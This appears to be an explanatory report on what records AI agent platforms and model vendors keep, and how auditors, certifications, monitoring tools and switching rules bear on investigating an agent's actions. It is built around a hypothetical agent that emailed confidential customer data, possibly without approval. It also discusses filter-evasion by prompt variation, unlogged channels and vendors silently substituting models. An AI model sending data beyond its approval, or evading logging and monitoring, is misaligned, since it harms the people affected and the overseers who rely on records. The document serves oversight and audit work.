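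Much of what these systems record depends on settings. Agent Script, the language in which customers define an Agentforce agent, has a setting for conversation logs, which Salesforce's *Agent Script Blocks* lists as "False" by default. Two companies could run agents with identical instructions and have very different evidence because only one changed that setting. The script also names the user account under which a customer-service agent runs. If a log entry contains only that account, it identifies the agent but not the person whose request started the run.

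Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a tool for exporting full traces, one session per request, for sessions that began within the previous 72 hours. If the recipient complained a day after the email, the company would have two days left to export the trace. After that, it would have to query the data inside Salesforce. The export includes only data that the requesting account can access, so an auditor with a restricted account might receive an incomplete trace.

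ServiceNow, whose platform many companies use for IT and staff requests, stores agent activity in database tables. Its *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists a table of each conversation's execution plans and another of the tools each plan ran. *Generative AI Controller tables* describes a separate table that logs prompts, responses and edited responses. A mapping links the agent's tasks to that log, so an auditor could in principle trace a tool call to the model output behind it. Only HR administrators can read HR-related entries. This protects employees, but someone auditing an HR agent may have to ask the department under audit for the evidence.

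Retention varies more than the content. The periods in the table come from the vendors, including Microsoft's description of its audit tiers, ServiceNow's newer agent reference and Google Cloud's *Conversation history*. The exception is the figure for Agentforce event logs, which comes from a reply in a community forum thread, *How to save a user's conversation log with an AgentForce employee agent?*

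| Record | How a customer turns it on or off | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Copilot Studio events | On by default; the customer can disable the audit log | 180 days, or longer in the premium tier |
| Microsoft: other companies' AI applications | The customer enables it and pays by the number of records | 180 days |
| Salesforce: enhanced event logs | Off by default | Seven days, according to the forum reply |
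| Salesforce: session traces | An administrator turns on data collection | Depends on the Salesforce service that stores them |
| ServiceNow: tool executions | The table comes with the agent product | 13 months |
| Google: customer conversations | The customer can disable logging | One year by default, two at most |

A complaint that arrived seven months after the email would be too late for Microsoft's standard log but not for ServiceNow's tool records.

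### What the AI Agent Index could establish

The AI Agent Index gives a wider view than the manuals because it records the same 45 pieces of information about each of 30 products. Staufer and colleagues gathered all 1,350 pieces from documentation, websites, demonstrations, papers and governance documents. They ran no experiments, and for open-source agents they read the documentation instead of analysing the code. At least one other person reviewed every entry. The Index describes the products as of 31 December 2025.

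The Index leaves out agents that companies build for internal use, so it can include a platform that a company might use to build an email agent, but not the finished agent or the logging around it.

Where the Index marks a product's stop control "None found" rather than "None", the control may still exist but be described only in a manual for paying customers. Companies seldom state publicly that a product lacks a feature, because they have little reason to do so.

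Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or about 17%. In the safety category, they found none for 135 of 240 entries (56%). The share of safety entries without information was 66% for enterprise agents (69 of 104), 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

The 66% combines eight fields: guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk evaluated, internal test results, third-party testing, benchmark results, bug bounties and known incidents. None of them covers whether the product keeps a log, so the figure does not measure missing audit records. An empty field for incidents could also mean that there was nothing to report. The figure is good evidence that enterprise vendors publish little about the safety of their agents, but it does not show that two-thirds of the safeguards are absent.

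The Index covers traces under a different heading, on how users can see what an agent does. Ten of the 30 products provided detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether many enterprise agents had monitoring of individual runs. Twelve products had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. A product could hide its steps from users but store them all for an administrator, or show reasoning on screen that is not kept after the session.

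The Index has no information about third-party testing for 23 products. It documents such testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. This field excludes general compliance audits, so a product whose vendor holds several security certificates could still be among the 23. HubSpot disclosed that a security firm had done penetration testing on its Breeze agents, meaning that the firm tried to break into them, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

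Developers did little to fill the gaps. Staufer and colleagues sent each company its draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. Only 23% responded at all, and they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. Some "None found" entries may therefore be missing documents that the developer could have pointed out. A company's failure to reply is weak evidence of anything worse, particularly because the four weeks included the year-end holidays. The 2024 edition had a higher response rate, which Staufer and colleagues attribute to its larger number of academic projects.

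### Survey figures on missing records

A survey of deployers could cover the internal agents the Index leaves out, but the published figures are hard to use. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls to contain agents and that 35% could not shut down a rogue one. It also cites an unnamed industry survey in which most organisations said they could not verify what their agents do across business systems, although more than a third had deployed agents in finance and accounting.

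IDC is a market research firm that sells advice on this subject, and its director of content marketing wrote the post. The post gives no sample size, question wording or method for any of the figures, and no funder for the unnamed survey. The containment figures also don't measure record-keeping, since a company may be unable to stop an agent and still have a full log of what it did. The answer about verification is ambiguous too, because a company might give it if it has no records, if nobody has examined them, or if they are in several unconnected systems.

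Better sampling would not solve all of this. According to ISACA's article, auditors have yet to settle which logs are sufficient, including whether they need a full trace of an agent's reasoning. Without a common standard, two companies with the same log could give opposite answers to a survey.

### What SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover

Vendors more often answer questions about their controls with an assurance report or a certificate. Staufer and colleagues found at least one documented compliance standard for 25 of the 30 products. Salesforce lists SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001, FedRAMP High and others for Agentforce, and Anthropic lists SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 for Claude Code.

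A SOC 2 report contains an independent accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is always in scope, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type I report, the firm assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, it also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

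The audited company defines the system that the report covers. It can leave out its subcontractors' controls, and the report lists other controls that customers have to operate themselves. In the email example, a report on the platform vendor might show that the vendor limited access to its log storage. The deployer would be responsible for turning on conversation logs and approving emails, and the vendor's auditor would not test either.

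Even a report on the deployer would probably not settle the complaint, because auditors usually test manual controls on a sample. Suppose the agent sent 10,000 emails, one of them without approval, and the auditor checked 25 at random. The auditor would have a 99.75% chance of missing that email. If 40 emails had gone out without approval, the auditor would still miss all of them about 90% of the time. When software applies a control automatically, auditors often test a single instance and then check how the company manages changes to the software. These tests are a sensible way to judge whether a control generally works, but they leave most individual actions unexamined.

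Vendors usually share the report only with customers and serious prospective buyers, under a confidentiality agreement, so the person who received the disputed email would be unlikely to see it. Some companies also publish a SOC 3 report, a shorter version for general readers that omits the detailed tests and their results.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, covering policies, responsibilities, assessments of risks and effects on people, and regular review. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits in between. Under one control, the organisation decides when its AI systems should keep event logs, at a minimum while they are in use. The certificate does not specify the fields in each log entry or show that the log for a given period is complete. Its scope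 may cover the vendor's development of a platform but not the agents that customers build on it. Outsiders can often see the certificate and its scope, but rarely the audit findings.

On some points, these documents are still better evidence than a manual. If a Type II report describes a test of who could alter the log store, an outside firm has checked a claim about the logs' integrity that would otherwise be supported only by the vendor's statement.

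### Secrecy and disclosure

Companies have good reasons not to publish their agents' records. A full trace of the email run would contain the customer data the complaint is about, so publishing it would repeat the disclosure. Traces can also help attackers by revealing tool names, internal addresses and the kinds of input that get past a filter. A competitor could use a few complete traces to copy the instructions and workflow that make a company's agent better. Vadlamani and colleagues write that AI companies are becoming less transparent about their data and models to protect a competitive advantage.

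These reasons are much weaker for a description of the records. A company could disclose which fields each entry has, how long it keeps entries, who can change them and whether it logs approvals, without revealing any customer's messages. An outsider could then tell whether the records are sufficient to check if the approval rule was followed. Microsoft and ServiceNow already publish much of this for their platforms, which suggests that the commercial cost is bearable. The deployer's own choices, such as which settings it changed and where it keeps approvals, remain undisclosed.

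Describing the records still carries some risk, because an attacker could learn which channels are not logged. Staufer and colleagues considered a similar objection to their Index, that documenting gaps could guide malicious actors to vulnerable products. They concluded that the benefits for deployers and the public outweighed the danger, partly because they reported only information that was already public. A deployer describing its own unpublished gaps could not make that argument, and might reasonably limit the details to customers and auditors until it had fixed the gaps.

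Secrecy also hurts companies commercially. A company gets no credit for excellent records if buyers cannot distinguish it from a company with none. Vadlamani and colleagues note that developers who partly opened models such as Llama and Qwen gained wider adoption because users could evaluate the models' performance. The comparison is imperfect because customers can test a model directly but have to trust a company's description of its logs.

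The person who received the disputed email has the strongest claim to see the actual trace entries. The company could provide only the entries about that email, with other customers' details removed. But the company would be choosing what to remove from the evidence against itself, and the recipient could not check those choices unless someone independent had seen the original trace.

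## Records held by the vendor and records the customer can keep

The company in the email example can give an investigator the original trace only if it saved that trace. Each time its agent calls a commercial model, the harness sends a request to the vendor's servers and receives a response, and either company may save a copy of both. Some of the evidence an audit needs exists only on the vendor's side. The customer can save most of the rest, but usually only while the agent is running.

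### The input the model received

A harness normally assembles the model's whole input at every step, including instructions, retrieved documents, earlier messages and tool results, so the customer can save it before sending it. But vendors also offer to store the conversation. With OpenAI's Responses interface, a harness can send just the newest message and the identifier of the previous response, and the server supplies the history, as OpenAI explains in its guide to reasoning models. The customer's log might then contain only "Yes, send it" and an identifier that is useless once OpenAI deletes the stored response.

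Even a full copy of the request may differ from what the model processed. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API adds the customer's reasoning settings to the prompt, may remove earlier reasoning, and sometimes turns reasoning off for a request without returning an error.

The vendor's copies last for different periods. The table combines OpenAI's data controls with Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

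| Vendor's copy | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests and responses | Stored responses: at least 30 days by default. Misuse-monitoring logs: up to 30 days | Deleted within 30 days; the most capable models require 30-day retention |
| Agent sessions that the vendor hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Files in the vendor's code containers | Until the container expires | Up to 30 days |
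| Content flagged as misuse | Longer than 30 days if the law or the prevention of harm requires it | Up to two years; classifier scores up to seven |

A policy of deleting records "within 30 days" sets a maximum, so it doesn't guarantee the customer any time to retrieve them. Anthropic states that it does not retain conversation content by default for most of its models. OpenAI keeps its misuse-monitoring logs to enforce its own policies, so they are not a reliable archive for customers.

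Who holds the records can also depend on where the customer bought the model. When a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud provider processes the data under its own retention terms. When the company uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the data under Anthropic's retention terms.

### The model's reasoning

Before writing the email, a recent model would usually produce some reasoning text, which might show why it included the confidential sentence. Customers now receive less of this text. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models returned a summary. On the newest Claude models, even the summary is off by default, and no setting returns the raw text. If a customer asks for the summary, a different model from the one that did the reasoning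 writes it.

OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning text from its hosted models. A June 2026 version of its *Reasoning models* guide says that customers have to opt in to summaries and may first have to verify their organisation. Microsoft offers similar summaries for the OpenAI models it hosts. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes a setting that returns summaries of Gemini's reasoning.

A customer who opts in may still receive an empty summary. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that three models were returning empty summaries when set to "concise". Google's *Gemini thinking* lists ordinary reasons for an empty summary, including the customer's settings, too little reasoning to summarise, and content such as images. An auditor who finds an empty field therefore can't conclude that the model did not reason. OpenAI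 also reports the number of reasoning tokens (the units in which vendors measure text) with each response. From that number, an auditor can tell that the model reasoned at length before writing the email, but not what it considered.

All three vendors can return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the harness sends back so that the model can continue its work. The customer can store this encrypted copy but cannot read it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, a user reports that his Claude Code session logs contained a 600-character signature and no reasoning text. The encrypted copy is still worth saving. Anthropic's servers decrypt it during later requests, so in principle Anthropic could decrypt it for an investigator if it still had the key and agreed to help.

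A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can avoid this problem. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can obtain the raw reasoning of its open models. That reasoning may still not explain the disputed sentence, because a model can leave out factors that influenced its answer.

### Tool calls, filter decisions and model names

The harness can record a tool call in full if it runs the tool itself, as with the mail tool in the example. With Claude's computer-use tool, which operates a screen, the screenshots also stay in the customer's environment. Other tools, such as OpenAI's hosted code container, run on the vendor's servers. If the agent had used that container to pick the recipients from a spreadsheet, the harness would have received the result, but OpenAI would delete the intermediate files with the container when it expired.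 If the code had selected the wrong customers, the saved result might not show why.

The customer typically sees a safety filter's outcome, such as a refusal with a category attached. Anthropic may keep the classifier's score for a flagged chat for seven years but the chat itself for only two, so for the last five years the score could exist without the text that produced it. Records of administrators' actions are kept for six years in Anthropic's activity feed but only 180 days in Microsoft's standard audit log.

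A filter can also change which model answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 can pass some queries about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic expected this in under 5% of sessions. A settings file that names Fable 5 therefore doesn't prove that Fable 5 wrote a given email. A harness should save the model name it requested and the model name in the response.

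The customer should also use the most specific model name available. OpenAI lists dated releases such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, which identify a version much more precisely than "gpt-5.5" does. All of these names are still the vendor's own statements about what it ran.

### Zero-retention terms

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a vendor keep their data. Under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer, and OpenAI ignores any request to store a response. If the company in the example had such an agreement, the vendor would have no copy of the confidential text for the auditor to compare with the company's log, and so could not show whether someone at the company had edited that log.

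A vendor can still hold records of a customer's sessions under a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep the text of flagged sessions. The agreements also exclude some features, including the agent sessions that OpenAI and Anthropic host. Anthropic does not block customers from using these features, so a developer could create a lasting transcript without realising it. This could also happen if a developer signed in with a personal account, because Anthropic applies zero retention only to sessions authenticated through an organisation that has the agreement.

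In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, including for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this policy with a system that OpenAI was testing in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, which checks related requests for signs of misuse while the content stays on storage the customer controls. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem but does not see the text.

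Anthropic announced a similar design in September. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers will be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models for their internal applications, according to its *Covered Models*.

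For an auditor, these systems mainly change who can delete the evidence. A customer that holds the data may be able to preserve it after a complaint without asking the vendor, but could also quietly delete it. The data may also not be enough for an audit, because both vendors designed these stores to detect misuse, which doesn't require recording who approved an email.

### Why a rerun is not a replay

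An investigator with the saved input might rerun the agent to see whether it writes the same email. The rerun can show how the agent behaves now, but it usually cannot reproduce what happened.

The model may have changed, because vendors retire old models and can point an undated model name to a newer release. An agent may behave quite differently afterwards. Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades broke their agents. Those teams could keep an old model only as long as the vendor offered it.

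Outputs also vary between runs of the same model. A model normally chooses each word with some randomness, which developers could once reduce through a setting called temperature. Recent Claude models accept only the default value. Even when developers could set the temperature to zero, identical outputs were not guaranteed, because small differences in how servers group and process requests can change the result.

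Part of the original run may be missing too. The container has expired, the stored conversation is gone, and the website the agent read may have changed. Encrypted reasoning is hard to reuse. OpenAI's models accept it only from the same model family, and several of the newest Claude models accept it only within the account that produced it or a linked one. If the investigator edits the instructions to test what caused the disclosure, some Claude models reject the old reasoning, because the API checks that the text before the reasoning is unchanged.

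Rerunning the saved input many times still provides some evidence. If the confidential sentence appears in 30 of 100 reruns, the input can lead to this kind of disclosure. If it appears in none, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce 100 clean runs only about 5% of the time. Both results describe the model that the vendor serves today, and they would apply to the original run only if the model and the rest of the setup were the same.

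### Checking which model the vendor serves

A customer can test whether a paid interface serves the model the vendor advertises. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published a statistical method for this called model equality testing. The tester sends the same prompts to the vendor's interface and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and compares the two sets character by character. If answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source, the test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

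The tester sets the false-alarm rate in advance. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a changed model 77.4% of the time in the median case. The changed models included compressed versions. When the researchers tested commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 of 31 produced answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A vendor might compress a model to save money or run it with different software, so this result does not establish fraud.

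Text comparison works less well against a vendor that is trying to avoid detection. Will Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that tests based only on text had trouble detecting subtle changes and vendors that used a substitute model for only some requests. Tests that used the probabilities a model assigns to each word did better, but many vendors do not provide these probabilities.

The method is harder to use on closed models because outsiders have no trusted copy to compare against. A customer could save a set of answers in February and check whether the model still produced similar ones in March. That would detect a change but could not show whether the February model was the one advertised. It also would not identify which model wrote a particular email, especially if the vendor had rerouted only that request.

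### Trace formats and OpenTelemetry

Saved records are less useful if only the vendor's software can interpret them. One platform may log an action as a "tool call" and another may log the same action as a "plugin event", so a company that changes vendors may have to translate its old traces before it can search them alongside new ones.

OpenTelemetry, the tracing standard described earlier, has conventions for generative AI that give these items common names. The named items include the operation, the vendor, the model requested, the model that responded and the number of tokens. In the 2025 versions, the operation and the vendor were always required, while the model that responded was only recommended. The text of prompts and responses and the arguments of tool calls were optional. A product could therefore follow the conventions without recording any of the disputed email's text.

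The conventions are still incomplete. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a security blog post from September, describes the fields for model calls as settled enough to build on. The fields for sessions, agent identities and handoffs between agents were still experimental, and some had changed names between releases. Darinor advises companies not to rely on those experimental fields for their most important evidence.

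Anthropic has a beta feature that exports traces in this format to a service of the customer's choice. The exported traces are subject to that service's retention rules instead of Anthropic's, so the customer could keep them after changing vendors.

A common format also does not ensure that records mean the same thing, as Wang and colleagues warn. One product might record a mail call as successful when the mail server accepts the message, and another when the harness submits the call. An auditor comparing the two would see identical fields but could misjudge whether an email had left the company.

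### What a customer can capture at the harness

A company that controls its harness can depend much less on the vendor's records by recording inputs and tool calls itself. Darinor proposes saving a snapshot of the input at every step, along with the exact tool call, the identity and permission under which the agent acted, and a fingerprint of the configuration. The agent could add entries to this store but not read, change or delete them.

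Darinor also recommends storing a hash of the input. At best, the hash can show that nobody has changed the input snapshot since the harness hashed it. It does not show that the harness sent that snapshot, or that the vendor passed it to the model unaltered, so Darinor's claim that the hash proves what the model received is too strong.

Most companies can afford the storage. Suppose each run has 20 steps with an average input of 50,000 tokens, or about 200 kilobytes of text. Full snapshots would take up 4 megabytes per run, and 10,000 runs a day would produce 40 gigabytes. Much of this text is repeated, because each step usually includes the previous ones, so the harness can save only the new part. Privacy may be a bigger problem than storage. The archive would hold the same confidential data that a zero-retention agreement keeps off the vendor's servers, and the company would have to protect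 it for years.

A customer that can choose among models does not necessarily control the agent's records. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, and many enterprise platforms let customers select from several. A customer that owns the harness can switch models and keep the same log format, but if the platform's vendor owns it, the vendor's logging and retention rules still apply after a switch. An agent with several models also needs a log that identifies the model used at each step, or the auditor may attribute an action, such as an email, to the wrong model.

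### A complaint after a change of vendor

Suppose the agent sent the email on 1 March and the vendor deleted its copies of the requests and responses 30 days later, on 31 March. The company moved to another vendor in April, and the recipient complained in May. The table shows what an auditor could still find out.

| Audit question | Without the company's own harness records | With them |
|---|---|---|
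| What did the email say, and who received it? | Yes, from the recipient or the mail gateway | Yes, and the auditor can match it to the tool call |
| Which customer records did the agent read? | Perhaps, if the database logged the agent's queries | Yes, if they came through the harness |
| What instructions and documents did the agent send to the model? | Unlikely, since no copy of the assembled input remains | Yes |
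| Did someone approve the email? | Only if another system recorded the approval | Yes, if approvals passed through the harness |
| Which model wrote it? | Perhaps the configured name, from old settings or invoices | The name the vendor returned, but no proof that it was accurate |
| Why did the model include the confidential sentence? | No | A summary at best, if the company had requested one |
| Did the vendor's filter score or flag the request? | No, unless the vendor kept a record and shares it | Only what the response reported |
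| Would the same model do it again? | No, since the input is gone | Only if the company can still get access to that model |

The harness records help most with the third question. With the saved input, the auditor can check whether the confidential text came from the customer database, an attached document or the employee's own request. That could determine who was responsible even if nobody ever sees the model's reasoning. But the records are not independent confirmation, because the company wrote them, and by May the vendor has probably lost the copy that could have supported or contradicted them.

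In this case, most of the vendor's evidence was gone before the company left. When the company moved in April, it may also have lost the account it needed to rerun the model with its old encrypted reasoning. If the vendor had hosted the whole agent and kept its session transcripts until the customer deleted them, the transcripts would still have existed after 31 March. The audit would then depend on whether someone exported them before the company closed its account.

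## How switching costs weaken a customer's monitoring

A company that can't move its agent to another vendor may look for faults less, because without the threat of leaving it can do little about those it finds. Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this idea mathematically in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* and conclude that a vendor with locked-in customers can satisfy every visible requirement while doing too little to prevent harm.

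### Three choices by a vendor and a deployer

The vendor moves first, choosing its level of auditability, *t*, and its mitigation, *e*, which is how much it does to reduce harm. In the email example, *t* might stand for the platform's logs and *e* for a filter that stops customer data from leaving. The deployer sees both, decides whether to buy, and then chooses how much to monitor, *m*. A regulator fines the vendor under a fixed rule if harm occurs and there is evidence of it.

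Without mitigation, harm occurs with probability θ. Mitigation lowers that probability to θ − *e*, with a minimum of zero. The probability of usable evidence is

p(t, m) = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where α and β measure how much evidence each unit of auditability and monitoring yields. More of either produces more evidence, with diminishing returns.

Evidence helps the deployer only if the deployer can use it to get something from the vendor, such as compensation. If switching were free, a deployer with evidence could recover a share δ of its loss. A switching cost *s* reduces that share to δ/(1 + *s*), which is half of δ at *s* = 1 and a tenth of δ at *s* = 9.

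The deployer keeps adding monitoring until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

kₘm = κ(θ − e) × δ/(1 + s) × β exp(−αt − βm)

The left side is the cost of the last unit of monitoring. The right side is the deployer's expected loss (κ is the size of the loss if harm occurs) multiplied by the share it can recover and by the extra chance of evidence from that unit. A higher *s* reduces the right side but not the left, so the two sides are equal at a lower *m*.

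In the model, customers buy if the vendor's auditability, *t*, reaches a required minimum, such as a certification standard, and ignore anything above it. The vendor therefore provides exactly the minimum, because extra auditability would win no sales, cost money and make a fine more likely. The deployer would respond to better vendor records by monitoring a little less, but Burnat and Davidson prove that the total evidence would still rise.

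Mitigation lowers the vendor's expected fine in two ways. It makes harm less likely, and it leads the deployer to monitor less, which makes evidence less likely. As long as some harm remains, the vendor's best choice is

e = (λF/kₑ) × [p + (1 − p)βm/(1 + βm) + Δ]

Here λF is the scale of the fine, kₑ determines how quickly mitigation becomes expensive, and Δ is the additional exposure from independent audits. The middle term in the brackets is the vendor's benefit from discouraging monitoring. When *s* rises and *m* falls, the first two terms shrink, so the vendor mitigates less and expected harm increases. Auditability stays at the minimum, so a buyer checking only the vendor's paperwork would notice no change. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance".

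### The worked example and the audit threshold

In the example, θ is 0.6, the required auditability is 0.2, and the other cost, sensitivity, loss and penalty parameters are all 1. The best outcome for society is *e* = 0.6, which eliminates the harm.

| Setting | *s* | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability alone | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
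| Portability and strong independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Portability alone cuts expected harm by about 27%. In the last row, the deployer stops monitoring because there is no harm left to find.

The audit term must be at least about 0.42 to eliminate the harm. Full mitigation is worth its cost to the vendor only when total exposure reaches 0.6. The required auditability supplies only 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 0.18, so independent audits have to supply the rest. Burnat and Davidson describe total exposure as an index, and it reaches 1.18 in the last row, so it isn't strictly a probability. If it is loosely read as one, the requirement means outsiders would have to raise the chance of usable evidence from 18% to 60%.

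The threshold is the same at every level of lock-in, because a deployer that faces no harm does not monitor, no matter how easily it could leave. The zero in the last row therefore does not depend on portability, and an audit term of 1 would also eliminate the harm at *s* = 9.

The same equations give an expected harm of about 0.21 if switching is free and 0.42 if it is impossible, so free switching removes only half the harm that occurs under complete lock-in. This fits Burnat and Davidson's description of lock-in as an amplifier of a problem that can exist without it.

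### How much depends on the assumptions

Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. In the model, the effects keep the same direction for any positive parameters as long as some harm remains, but their sizes are not evidence about real companies.

The model also assumes that the deployer can observe the vendor's mitigation before buying. Buyers of commercial agents usually can't, since vendors publish little about their safeguards. If *e* is hidden, the vendor can no longer discourage monitoring by mitigating more, so the middle term in its equation disappears. Expected harm in the example is then about 0.39 with high lock-in and 0.33 with portability alone, so portability cuts harm by 17% instead of 27%. The audit threshold stays at 0.42.

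A more serious weakness of the model is that the deployer monitors only to recover its losses from the vendor. Real monitoring can also prevent harm, for example when an employee stops the email before it goes out. A company that can't leave a poor vendor might monitor more, because it has to catch the vendor's mistakes itself. Adding prevention to the model would weaken the link between lock-in and monitoring, and could reverse it.

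A customer often needs the vendor's records to monitor at all. Better records could therefore lead the customer to monitor more, and a vendor could suppress monitoring by withholding them. The equation for evidence does not account for this, because it treats vendor records and customer monitoring as substitutes.

Burnat and Davidson call independent audit rights the strongest single lever in the model, but this follows partly from how they wrote the equation. They add Δ to the other evidence at no cost, and the vendor cannot reduce it. A real auditor would need many of the records that *t* describes. If the auditor's reach were proportional to *t*, which is 0.2 in the example, the audit term would have to be five times as large to have the same effect. The paper's terms for incident reporting and for liability tied directly to harm enter the vendor's equation in the same way as Δ, so in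 the example a value of 0.42 for either would also eliminate the harm. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that a captured or ceremonial audit adds little.

Finally, the analysis assumes a single vendor that sells once and has no reputation to protect. Competitors could win customers by offering better records or making it easier to leave. Burnat and Davidson note that repeated dealings might discipline vendors, but might also entrench symbolic compliance.

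### What it costs to move an agent

Some switching costs come from the model. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, tests and the surrounding software "lock onto specific model behaviors". Three-quarters of the teams they studied used no formal benchmarks, so many would have to rely on live trials or expert judgement to check that a replacement model worked. But 70% used off-the-shelf models without retraining them, so they would have less to rebuild if they switched.

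Interfaces between the model and the harness can also break. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes six failures from when researchers used different vendors' models to run an agent that extracts data from datasheets. In one, the harness was written for replies in Anthropic's format. It could not recognise another model's replies as tool calls or final answers, so the agent used up all its turns without making progress.

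The same agent later failed without any change of vendor. An update caused a hosted Qwen model to repeat a fragment of text instead of calling a tool whenever the tool's description was long. The server still reported every call as successful, and the fault was visible only in the harness's record of each call. Detecting such faults is a good reason for a customer to keep these records even if it can't get anything from the vendor, but Burnat and Davidson's model leaves that reason out.

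Careful design can reduce switching costs. *GENESIS* (2026), a system of agents for building and testing 6G mobile networks, keeps its instructions in plain text files, so moving to another agent framework mainly requires connecting those files to it. The agents may still behave differently after the move. *MOOSEnger* (2026) describes an agent for physics simulations whose harness works with different models. With this harness, the open model Gemma 4 31B produced runnable simulations in 76.5% of cases, compared with none on its own, but it still did worse than GPT 5.2. The paper recommends running the same tests on every substitute model.

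Changing the model may be easier than leaving the platform that holds the company's data. Many companies use SAP's software for finance and operations. The research firm Forrester warned that new SAP rules would restrict other vendors' agents and large-scale data extraction, CIO Dive reported. A company with a fully portable agent could then be unable to connect that agent to the company's own business records.

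Surveys suggest that large companies are rarely tied to a single model vendor. In a Harris Poll for Dataiku, which sells AI software, 81% of 600 chief information officers expected to rely on at least two vendors in 2026. *Andreessen Horowitz Survey on Enterprise AI* describes a similar spread of spending among 100 technology leaders at large companies, with Anthropic gaining customers fastest. But the investment firm's own account, *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, reports that switching costs are rising and that many OpenAI customers still use older models because they "work well enough".

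These results do not measure how hard it is to move an agent that is already running. A company can use three vendors for three agents and be locked in with each. Anthropic's growth may have come from new projects, and a customer that keeps an old model may be satisfied with it. The surveys also do not test whether locked-in customers monitor less, which is the claim Burnat and Davidson's argument depends on most. Burnat and Davidson suggest studying companies before and after they change vendors, or before and after a law makes switching easier.

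### What the EU Data Act lets a customer take

The EU's Data Act is such a law, and its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. They cover "data processing services", a category based on cloud computing. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4 22 gennaio 2026* (2026) confirms that the category includes software platforms and finished applications as well as rented servers.

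It is less clear whether the rules cover AI services, and Latham & Watkins' *EU Data Act* treats this as an open question. A post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that the rules are hard to read as excluding model interfaces sold to businesses, and that they clearly cover cloud-hosted model platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. They probably do not cover consumer chat products, because the user is buying answers rather than computing. By that reasoning, they probably do cover a business platform where customers build and manage their own agents.

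According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a departing customer can take two kinds of material. "Exportable data" are the service's inputs and outputs and the metadata that the customer's use generates. "Digital assets" include applications, settings and access rights that the customer may use independently of its contract with the old vendor. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes these as essentially content the customer uploaded. Vendors can withhold their own intellectual property and trade secrets. The definitions do not mention agents, so the table is an interpretation.

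| Item | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Prompts, replies and the text of the email | Exportable data |
| Times, user names, tool calls and approvals in the log | Exportable data, unless the vendor can show that some fields are trade secrets |
| Instructions that the customer wrote | Exportable data or digital assets |
| Approval settings and permissions | Digital assets, if the customer's right to use them does not depend on the old contract |
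| The vendor's harness and built-in instructions | Excluded |
| Raw reasoning and safety-filter scores | Open to dispute, because the customer's use generates them but the vendor may claim secrecy or security risks |

The contract has to list everything the customer can export and any internal data the vendor exempts as trade secrets. A buyer could therefore learn before signing whether they can export the tool-call log.

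The notice period can last up to two months, and the move can normally take up to 30 days, or up to seven months if the vendor shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. The contract must guarantee that the vendor erases the customer's exportable data once the switch has succeeded and that retrieval period has ended. Erasure protects privacy but, like a zero-retention agreement, leaves an auditor without the vendor's copy.

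The switching rules do not require a vendor to create a log or keep one longer than it normally would. If the vendor in the earlier example deleted its requests and responses on 31 March, a customer that left in April would have no right to recover them. The rules give rights only to the vendor's customer, not to the person who received the disputed email.

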